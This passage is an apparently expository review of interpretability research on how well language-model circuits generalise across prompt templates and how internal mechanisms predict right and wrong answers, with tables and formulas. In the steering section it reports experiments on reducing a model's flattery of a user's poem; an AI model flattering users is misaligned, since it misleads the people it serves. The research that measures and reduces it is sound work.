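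The original prompts used only 16 subjects and six verb forms. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verbs. The model's own preference was weaker for the new verbs, at 2.19, but the circuit still controlled about the same share of it.

Averages like these can hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the worst cases of three well-known circuits. For each circuit, they formed a million pairs from 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts. For each pair, they kept the circuit's connections, took the activations for all other connections from the replacement prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

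| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the full model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 0.6%. So the indirect-object circuit's output was far from the model's even on average. One likely reason is that the replacement prompts could differ in the place and the object as well as the names, whereas the original dataset varied only the names. Varying all three is a stricter test than a claim about choosing between two names requires, so the patterns among the failures are more useful than their size.

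The worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the docstring circuit shared one replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the test prompt didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit failed less severely, and its most likely answer matched the model's on all ten of its worst pairs.

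They also worked out how many tests a worst-case estimate needs. To get an upper bound on the true $p$-th percentile, a researcher can use a slightly higher percentile, $p + \varepsilon$, of $n$ independent results. The bound holds with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

An exact calculation with the binomial distribution requires far fewer tests than this formula. For example, the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 results is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. But the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and the indirect-object prompts contained only eight different objects.

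### New templates and added distractors

Yao and colleagues next changed the structure of their sentences. The table shows the circuit's sufficiency on each version.

| Change to the sentence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Relative clause instead of "to the cabinet" | 80% or 89%, depending on the type of clause |
| Nothing between the subject and the verb | 78% |
| Adjective before either noun | 83% or 86% |
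| Phrase added at the start | 81% or 85% |
| Longer distracting phrase | 88% |
| Adverb just before the verb | 42% |

With an adverb before the verb, swapping the circuit's activations reduced $G$ from 3.70 to only 0.56, so the model still preferred the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only when the prediction comes straight after a noun phrase. If so, the first part of the circuit could still be correct, and researchers would need to look for different neurons at the end. An overall average would have hidden this failure, because the circuit did well on all the other versions.

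They also moved the circuit's activations from one template to another. Activations from sentences with relative clauses produced 95 to 97% of the full change in the original template, but activations from sentences with nothing between the subject and the verb produced only 59%. The circuit seems to carry the same information in all these templates, though not always with the same strength.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found much less stability in GPT-2 small. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks.

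Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless ways. This can cause steering to fail. In one of their examples, a change based on a circuit from another sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones.

Training models to have fewer nonzero weights did not clearly lead them to use the same circuit for a task across prompt templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes rather than merging two ways of doing one task.

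The two agreement studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different models and tested different things. Yao and colleagues tested whether one circuit could control the verb in several templates, while Wu and colleagues compared the connections that repeated searches selected. A circuit can work on a new template even if a search on that template would select other connections.

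Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked more closely at what changes between templates. Their method traces why each attention head attends where it does. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ is

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, with strengths $\sigma_k$. The method measures what each earlier component contributes along these directions, then removes the most influential contributions, called signals, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It needs only one run of the model and no comparison prompt,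 so researchers can use it on texts that have no natural counterpart.

On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters based on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended more on the wording. One of GPT-2's name mover heads appeared in both clusters but received very different signals. These signals marked the correct name as the second item in a pair when it came second in the opening clause, but the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure when the name came first. A list of components would therefore have shown the same head doing the same job, without showing the difference in how the model found the name.

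The descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote and checked them. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fit. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

### Circuits that combine several mechanisms

A high faithfulness score on a mixed set of prompts doesn't show that the model processes them all the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They kept the top 5% of connections in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

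| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts worked on both tasks mostly because it contained connections from the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who saw only its scores could easily have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

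They then applied the same reasoning within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words. For two variants $i$ and $j$, they measured how much worse the circuit from $i$ did on $j$ than $j$'s own circuit:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. They counted a failure only when the difference was larger than expected from resampling the test prompts. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models.

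| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, however, always transferred, so how far a circuit generalises depends heavily on the task.

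The overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they list the connections that account for 99% of the total importance score. They compress each list to 20 numbers, group similar prompts with a standard clustering method, and search for a circuit for each group.

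The grouping separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, it also put at least 87% of the prompts into groups dominated by one variant. But the circuits from these groups showed a clear division between the variants for only four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, grouping did not consistently beat a random split. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants in each task, which an auditor with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know. The groups are best treated as suggestions about where to look for a second mechanism.

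### Several mechanisms or a mistaken finding

When a circuit fails on a new template, the model may be using a different mechanism there, in which case the original finding was correct but applied to fewer prompts than its name suggested. Or the original finding may have been wrong from the start, for example because the circuit search fitted accidental features of the first examples.

The quickest check is to test the old circuit on new prompts from its own template. If it passes, researchers can search for a circuit on the new template with the same method and size limit, then test both circuits on both templates. The most informative test is to remove the parts unique to one circuit from the full model. If the model has two mechanisms, removing the parts unique to the old circuit should hurt performance on the old template much more than on the new one, and removing those unique to the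 new circuit should do the reverse.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old circuit fails on new prompts from its own template | The original finding was wrong |
| The new circuit works on both templates, but the old one works only on its own | The old circuit is incomplete, or the new template needs extra steps |
| Each circuit works only on its own template, and removing its exclusive parts damages only that template | The model has several mechanisms |
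| Each circuit's exclusive parts help equally on both templates | The model has one mechanism, and the searches picked different parts of it |

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a test of this kind to study circuits found on words of different frequency. They started with the connections that all the circuits shared, added those found in only one circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on each set of words:

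$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other sets}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own set}}$$

A value near 1 means the extra connections are useful in general, while a value near 0 means they are specific to one set. Results ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across models.

They also compared the overlap between groups with the overlap between repeated searches. In their largest model, two circuits from the same set of words overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different sets by 0.366. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the search. Variation between searches can't explain the results of Wu and colleagues, whose circuits overlapped substantially within each group of templates and hardly at all between groups. Their result is much better evidence of a real difference, but only a functional test can show whether the two groups' circuits do different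 things.

A less noisy search makes such comparisons easier. Wu and colleagues changed how EAP-IG averages its gradients. The original method gives each of the $K$ steps between the two prompts the same weight, while theirs weights each step by how much the activation $a$ changes during it:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x^k}\left(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the outcome measure and $x^k$ is the input at step $k$. Repeating the search on new samples from one template produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

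One-way transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the circuits for common words, which could explain the gap. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so size can't explain their 86 one-way pairs. Even so, one circuit in a pair may have used its limited number of connections on parts that the other variant also needed.

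The evidence for several mechanisms is strongest for the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, and for the GPT-2 head that received different signals. The natural next test for those pairs would be to remove, for each circuit, the parts found only in that circuit, along with any likely backups.

### Sentences from ordinary text

Ordinary sentences rarely come in matched pairs, so someone has to write the second sentence. Yao and colleagues collected 80 sentences from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, in which the model had to predict a verb. They wrote a partner for each by hand, changing the subject from singular to plural or from plural to singular. On these pairs, the circuit's sufficiency was 82% and its necessity was 73%, compared with 83% and 78% on the original template.

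This is good evidence that the circuit isn't a product of the template. But 80 sentences are too few to reveal rare failures, and a sentence could be included only if a small edit produced a sensible partner. Sentences with several possible subjects or an unusual word order may be harder to edit, and a simple circuit also seems most likely to fail on them. It would help if researchers reported how many sentences they rejected and why.

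The circuit also leaves out part of the mechanism, since another attention head and some neurons at the preposition carry information about number. Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand, so other researchers might reasonably have included different components.

A finding can also stop applying when the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. In Pythia-1b, one attention head carried most of the information about number early in training and a different head did so at the end, although the model's accuracy changed little. Yao and colleagues also studied ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model. The head that mattered most after 2,000 steps still mattered most at the end in only four of them. Anyone who relies on a particular component should therefore repeat the tests after each update to the model.

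### A circuit for one question

If each way of asking a question can produce a different circuit, one response is to look for the connections a model uses to answer one particular question, rather than a circuit for the whole task. Wu and Barez (2026) do this in *Query Circuits* and test it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They compare each question with a version that lacks the key fact or cue.

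Miller and colleagues found that the usual faithfulness score can reach extreme values on single prompts, because it divides by a difference that may be close to zero. On one of Wu and colleagues' agreement sentences, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 connections but rose to about 80 when they allowed more connections.

Wu and Barez replace the usual score with normalised deviation faithfulness:

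$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{altered}}}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

For multiple-choice questions, $L$ is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. $L_{\text{model}}$ and $L_{\text{circuit}}$ are the full model's and the circuit's results on the original question, and $L_{\text{altered}}$ is the full model's result on the altered one. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model exactly, and scores can't go below 0. The score falls by the same amount whether the circuit favours the right answer more than the model does or equally less.

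In one of their examples, $L$ was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the altered question and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual score was 2.15, which looks like a great success, while NDF was 0. But NDF still divides by the same small difference between $L$ for the model and $L$ for the altered question. The circuit's $L$ was only 0.14 away from the model's, and the same error would have received a good score with a larger denominator. In another example, the model did better on the altered question than on the original, so the alteration had not removed what the model needed. Researchers should therefore report the three values of $L$ as well as the final score.

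The search is also less reliable when it can't average over many prompts. Wu and Barez noticed that a search on a paraphrase sometimes found a better circuit for the original question than a search on the question itself. This led to a procedure they call best-of-N sampling:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Use EAP-IG to score every connection, separately for the question and each paraphrase.
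3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

On MMLU, circuits found by sampling had an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of those in the model, a one-billion-parameter Llama. A search that used only the original question needed about 200,000 connections, or 51.7%, to do as well. Sampling also did better than the original-question search on ARC Challenge. Averaging the scores from all ten versions gave no improvement over that search, perhaps because averaging dilutes connections that matter only for the original wording.

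Choosing the best of ten circuits and reporting the score used to choose it favours circuits that scored well by luck. The average reported score can only rise as paraphrases are added, even if the extra circuits are otherwise no better. A fairer test would choose the circuit on the original question and score it on another paraphrase not used in the search.

Wu and Barez do provide some evidence that the chosen circuits reflect more than luck. For one indirect-object prompt, the circuits from all the versions and the circuit for the whole task shared 66 connections out of 500. They also studied 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the pronoun that matched a gender stereotype. Switching off gender-related features in the highest-scoring circuits reduced this bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring circuits. Even with the highest-scoring circuits, though,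 the gap in probability between "he" and "she" fell by only 0.06 from about 0.54.

### Long answers and user requests

Many requests have no single right token. If someone asks a model to criticize a poem, flattery might appear anywhere in the several paragraphs of its reply. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) measure how an intervention changes the probability of a whole answer.

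They start with two requests that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" The model answers both, which gives a prose answer $r_{\text{prose}}$ and a verse answer $r_{\text{verse}}$. They then run the model on the prose request, replace the output $z$ of one attention head with its output from the verse request, and calculate

$$\log \pi\big(r_{\text{verse}} \mid \text{prose request},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}\big) - \log \pi\big(r_{\text{prose}} \mid \text{prose request},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}\big)$$

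where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an entire answer. A higher value means that the head does more to make verse likely. The comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which word makes an answer a poem. However, the model processes each word of the stored answer with the earlier words in view. Once a few lines of verse are in place, they make more verse likely whatever the head does, so the first few words may account for much of the effect.

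Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked the heads with 50 pairs of requests for each of three behaviours: refusing, criticising instead of flattering, and writing in verse. They then steered the top-ranked heads in three open models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and generated new answers. A larger model rated these answers, and a steered answer counted as a success only if it got the top rating for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The larger model's ratings agreed with a human rater's in 82 to 95% of cases.

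| How they chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Gradient approximation to patching | 40% |
| Probes | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Setting each head to zero | 26% |

These averages include many poor combinations of steering strength and number of heads. With good settings, steering no more than 5% of the heads achieved a success rate of at least 80%, except for refusal in one model. Heads selected by patching worked better on average than those selected by probes, but random heads did surprisingly well. For criticism, steering a random 3% of the heads gave a 100% success rate. For some models and behaviours, steering every head also worked as well as steering a selected few. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the model normally controls the behaviour through the selected heads.

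The method did less well on requests from other datasets, with success rates of 40 to 80% for refusal, 20 to 80% for verse and 10 to 30% for reducing flattery. The original flattery pairs differed in whether the user loved or hated a haiku. Intervening on a head that carries the user's opinion could make the answer more critical by making the model respond as if the user disliked the poem. The model would still be agreeing with the user, so there is little reason to expect the intervention to make it more independent on other subjects.

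The verse test is the closest of these experiments to real use because its writing prompts came from Reddit users. But those users were writing for other people, and exam questions are even less like what users ask an assistant. A stronger test would use a random sample of real requests, collected with users' permission and stripped of personal details. Researchers would decide in advance what counts as the behaviour and which requests to exclude. Raters would then compare steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers from a control intervention, without being told which was which. The reported total should include the excluded requests. If half the requests have no usable comparison, an intervention that works on 80% of the rest has been shown to work on only 40% of the sample.

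## Check whether the mechanism explains right and wrong answers

Interventions can show that a mechanism controls a model's answers without explaining why some of those answers are wrong. If a model relies on a mechanism to answer a kind of question correctly, the model should tend to be right on new inputs where the mechanism is present and wrong where it is absent. Wrong answers with the mechanism present and right answers without it each have their own likely explanation.

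| | Mechanism present | Mechanism absent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | As predicted | The model probably has another route, such as a memorised answer |
| Wrong answer | The error probably arises before or after the mechanism | As predicted |

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ways to run this test. Both start with verified prompts, which the model answers correctly. The researchers propose an algorithm for the task and use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model represents the algorithm's variables. They then score new prompts by how clearly the model represents those variables in the same place.

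### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

One of their tasks asks questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $12? Item: $8." The proposed algorithm makes two checks and answers "Yes" only if both succeed:

$$P = [\text{price} > \text{lower bound}], \qquad Q = [\text{price} < \text{upper bound}], \qquad \text{output} = P \text{ and } Q$$

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues located $P$ in layers 8 to 10 and $Q$ in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

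Suppose the same question uses Turkish lira instead of dollars and the model answers "Yes". If it used the algorithm, it must have represented $P$ as true. Counterfactual simulation checks this by copying the part of the activation that represents $P$ from the lira prompt into several verified dollar prompts. The results in this table are invented.

| Verified prompt | Original answer | Answer expected if $P$ becomes true | Answer after the transplant |
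|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $15, item $7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $9 to $18, item $3 | No | Yes | No |
| $2 to $6, item $4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $3 to $8, item $11 | No | No | No |

Three of the four answers match, so the score is 0.75. In general, for a new prompt $x$ and $k$ verified prompts $b_i$, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{V \leftarrow v(x)}(b_i) = A_{V \leftarrow \hat v(x)}(b_i)\big]$$

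Here $v(x)$ is the part of the activation that represents the variable $V$, and $\hat v(x)$ is the value $V$ should have. $N$ is the network and $A$ is the algorithm. Another version averages the probability of the expected answer instead of counting matches. Using several verified prompts makes it less likely that a match depends on some other detail of one prompt.

The last two prompts in the example would match even if the transplant did nothing, so only the first two provide information about $P$. The researcher would then repeat the procedure for $Q$. Huang and colleagues noticed that the model seems to answer "No" as soon as $P$ is false, without checking $Q$, so a missing $Q$ is not a sign of an error when $P$ is false.

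The expected value $\hat v(x)$ can come from the model's own answer, as in the example, or from the new prompt. Huang and colleagues allow either on the indirect-object task. But a researcher who finds the name that appears only once in the prompt already knows the right answer and could grade the model without looking inside it. For questions whose answers nobody has checked, the value has to come from the model's answer.

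Value probing is cheaper because it doesn't require extra runs on verified prompts. The researcher trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to read the variable's value from the part of the activation that represents it, $h_V$. The score is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j \; p\big(V = v_j \mid h_V(x)\big)$$

If the classifier assigns $P$ a probability of 97% on one lira prompt and 55% on another, the second answer is more suspect. The activation on the second prompt may lie between the usual groups for "true" and "false", or outside both. A linear classifier is better at detecting activations between the groups, because it can be very confident about an activation far from its decision boundary even when that activation lies outside both groups.

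An ordinary correctness probe needs examples of wrong answers for training, but counterfactual simulation and value probing need only right ones. This is an advantage when a model rarely fails.

### Results on ten changed prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks, including the price questions and naming the indirect object. In the other three, the model had to name the country a city is in, answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions, or follow an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter. For each task, they chose two changes to the prompts that made the model less accurate without changing how the task should be solved. Adding typos, for example, reduced its accuracy on the price questions from 96% to 80%.

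Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The metric was AUROC, with right answers as the positive cases. The table gives results for six of the ten changes. For confidence, which is based on output token probabilities, it shows the best of four versions.

| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira instead of dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
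| Chinese names in the indirect-object task | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City questions in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City questions with examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option in MMLU | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded question about Harry Potter | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Some of its leads were narrow. For city questions in another language and the reworded Harry Potter question, its lead over confidence was about as large as the variation between data samples. Value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation, scoring only 0.611 on the Chinese names, for example.

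On the original prompts, the causal methods had less of an advantage. The last-token probe scored highest on the price and Harry Potter tasks, at 0.955 and 0.940. A researcher who tested only on the original prompts would have chosen this probe for the price task, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

On the original MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. MMLU's 57 subjects share little except the multiple-choice format, and the proposed variable was the position of the right option. That variable can't show how the model works out an answer in law or algebra, and many of its errors presumably begin during that process.

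The size of the change also matters. In one version of the city task, the prompt contained two example cities from the same country, and counterfactual simulation predicted errors better than confidence only when the change seriously disrupted the model. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and the two methods predicted errors about equally well (0.932 for counterfactual simulation and 0.933 for confidence). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation barely changed, at 0.931.

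### An outside test on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to a more practical problem. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote programs and then judged whether its own programs were correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on working and on faulty programs, was a mediocre 57 to 74%, so it would be useful to know which judgements to trust.

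The researchers used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace that controlled the judgement. They trained each method on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on the other two languages. The table gives each method's AUROC for distinguishing right judgements from wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
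| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the whole activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, the results support Huang and colleagues. In a new language, the value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.063). Probes on random six-dimensional subspaces scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of dimensions can't explain the advantage. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

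The advantage also disappeared for Qwen when the researchers trained the methods on competition puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.453 and the value probe 0.485, both worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.552. When the researchers trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, both causal methods did about as well as confidence.

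Much of the successful prediction came from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only judgements of programs for the same problem, the causal methods and the ordinary probe all scored about 0.62 for Qwen in a new language. They also used probes to predict whether the programs themselves worked. A probe that read Qwen's activations before Qwen had written any code scored 0.891, and one that read them while Qwen was judging the finished program scored 0.886.

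A high AUROC can therefore reflect only which questions are difficult, not how the model answers them. To support a claim about a mechanism, researchers should also compare right and wrong answers to the same question, or to questions of equal difficulty.

### Why a causal variable may not predict errors

Huang and colleagues found that, across layers and subspaces, representations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better. But this relationship did not hold as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

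For example, suppose the model in the price task always gets $P$ right and makes all its mistakes on $Q$. Swapping $P$ would change the answers exactly as the algorithm predicts, so the IIA for $P$ would be perfect. But $P$ would be correct whether the model's answer was right or wrong, so it couldn't explain the errors.

Campos and colleagues found a clearer case in gpt-oss. In layers 17 to 21, swapping the subspace almost always transferred the judgement, with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95. Yet the value probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than with random subspaces. It scored higher in layers 11 and 13, at 0.56 to 0.68, although the IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64. This may be because the later layers hold a finished "Yes" or "No", which controls the output however the model arrived at it. But in Qwen, layers with an IIA of 0.95 remained informative, so IIA doesn't reliably indicate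 whether a layer is informative.

A variable can also have a clear but wrong value. If the model misreads a price and clearly represents $P$ as true when it is false, transplanting that value will make verified prompts behave as if $P$ were true, and counterfactual simulation will give the wrong answer a high score. This is a basic limit of both methods when nobody knows the right answer, because they test whether the model's answer follows from a clearly represented value, not whether the value is true.

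Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar problem with probes trained on correctness. Four open models answered maths and film questions and then judged their own answers. Lu compared right answers that a model confidently rejected with wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A direction based on the difference between right and wrong answers should have scored the rejected right answers higher. When Lu derived the direction from one subject and applied it to the other, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher in all eight comparisons. The direction seemed to track the model's opinion of its answer more than whether the answer was right. Lu selected these cases deliberately, so they don't show how common the problem is, but a warning would be most useful for confident mistakes.

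Interventions can also fail on a direction that predicts well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions that detect true statements in many domains were less effective for changing a model's behaviour than domain-specific directions. One suggested explanation is that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones and only the specific ones affect the output. Such a direction could still be useful for monitoring, even though it would poorly describe how the model reaches its answers.

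### The same sums in words

Counterfactual simulation requires a proposed algorithm, but researchers can test whether a known circuit is active without specifying what it computes. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) used the consistency of a model's circuits across parts of a task to predict how well the model generalises. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to individual problems.

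They tested 13 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats: digits, English words, Spanish words and Italian words. In English, for example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits but much lower with words.

For each model, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for problems written in digits. They then measured how much each problem in words relied on this set of neurons, $S$:

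$$\text{loading}(x) = \sum_{u \in S}\big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big)\,\nabla_u M$$

Here $x'$ is the same problem with plus and minus exchanged, $a_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, and $\nabla_u M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that activation. $M$ measures how much higher the model scores its own answer to $x$ than its own answer to $x'$. The method therefore works without an answer key and in formats where the model is usually wrong.

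| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Models in which loading predicted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 12 of 13 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 11 of 13 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 9 of 13 |

The overlap is the number of neurons the two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish, but the trend in Italian was not significant. Loading correlated moderately with right answers on individual problems (median 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the language).

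To check that the gradients weren't misleading, de Varda and colleagues patched the neurons directly. They put the circuit's activations from $x$ into a run on $x'$ and measured how much of the model's preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the effect was larger on problems that the model solved than on problems it failed. Random neurons, matched in number at each layer, predicted success much less well.

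Low loading predicted failure better than high loading predicted success. When a model barely used the digit circuit, it was almost always wrong, but when it used the circuit, it could still fail, possibly because it also had to read the number words correctly and write out the result. Low overall accuracy exaggerates this asymmetry. In Italian, always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time for a typical model. The success rate also rose with the loading, which is more informative.

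The quality of the original circuit also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on correctly solved digit problems predicted success in English with a correlation of 0.38, compared with −0.05 for a circuit found on incorrectly solved ones. Researchers therefore need to take their reference circuit from a format in which the model is usually right.

Entropy is simpler to measure than loading and predicted correctness as well or better. It measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and computing it takes only one ordinary run. De Varda and colleagues divided the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's correctness among several predictors. Loading accounted for 11.0% and entropy for 11.9% in English, 5.3% and 20.4% in Spanish, and 6.0% and 11.1% in Italian. Loading still added some information in every language, and it matched or beat two probes trained on digit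 problems.

### How easily an intervention changes an answer

Another approach is to measure the smallest intervention that changes a model's answer, which Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) call the causal robustness margin in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. A small margin suggests that the computation behind the answer is fragile, which they call mechanistic uncertainty.

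They use Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects the words a model may produce later. At the last token of the prompt, they find the word that the lens ranks first most often across the last ten layers. They then push the activations in those layers towards or away from that word, increasing the strength until the answer changes in meaning:

$$\alpha^*(x) = \min |\alpha| \quad \text{such that } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}\,v_\ell \;\text{ changes the answer}$$

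Here $v_\ell$ is the word's direction at layer $\ell$. A margin of 0.05 means the answer changed when the push was 5% as long as the activation at each layer. Komanduri and colleagues tried strengths up to 0.50.

In all 15 combinations of three open models and five question sets, right answers had a larger average margin than wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia questions, the averages were 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. The margin detected errors with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75, but token entropy alone did better in 11 of the 15 combinations.

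Adding the margin to entropy improved the AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations, but it made the predictions worse for all three models on medical exam questions. The margin helped most consistently when added to self-consistency, which compares ten sampled answers to the same question. Gemma's AUROC on the trivia questions rose from 0.653 to 0.752.

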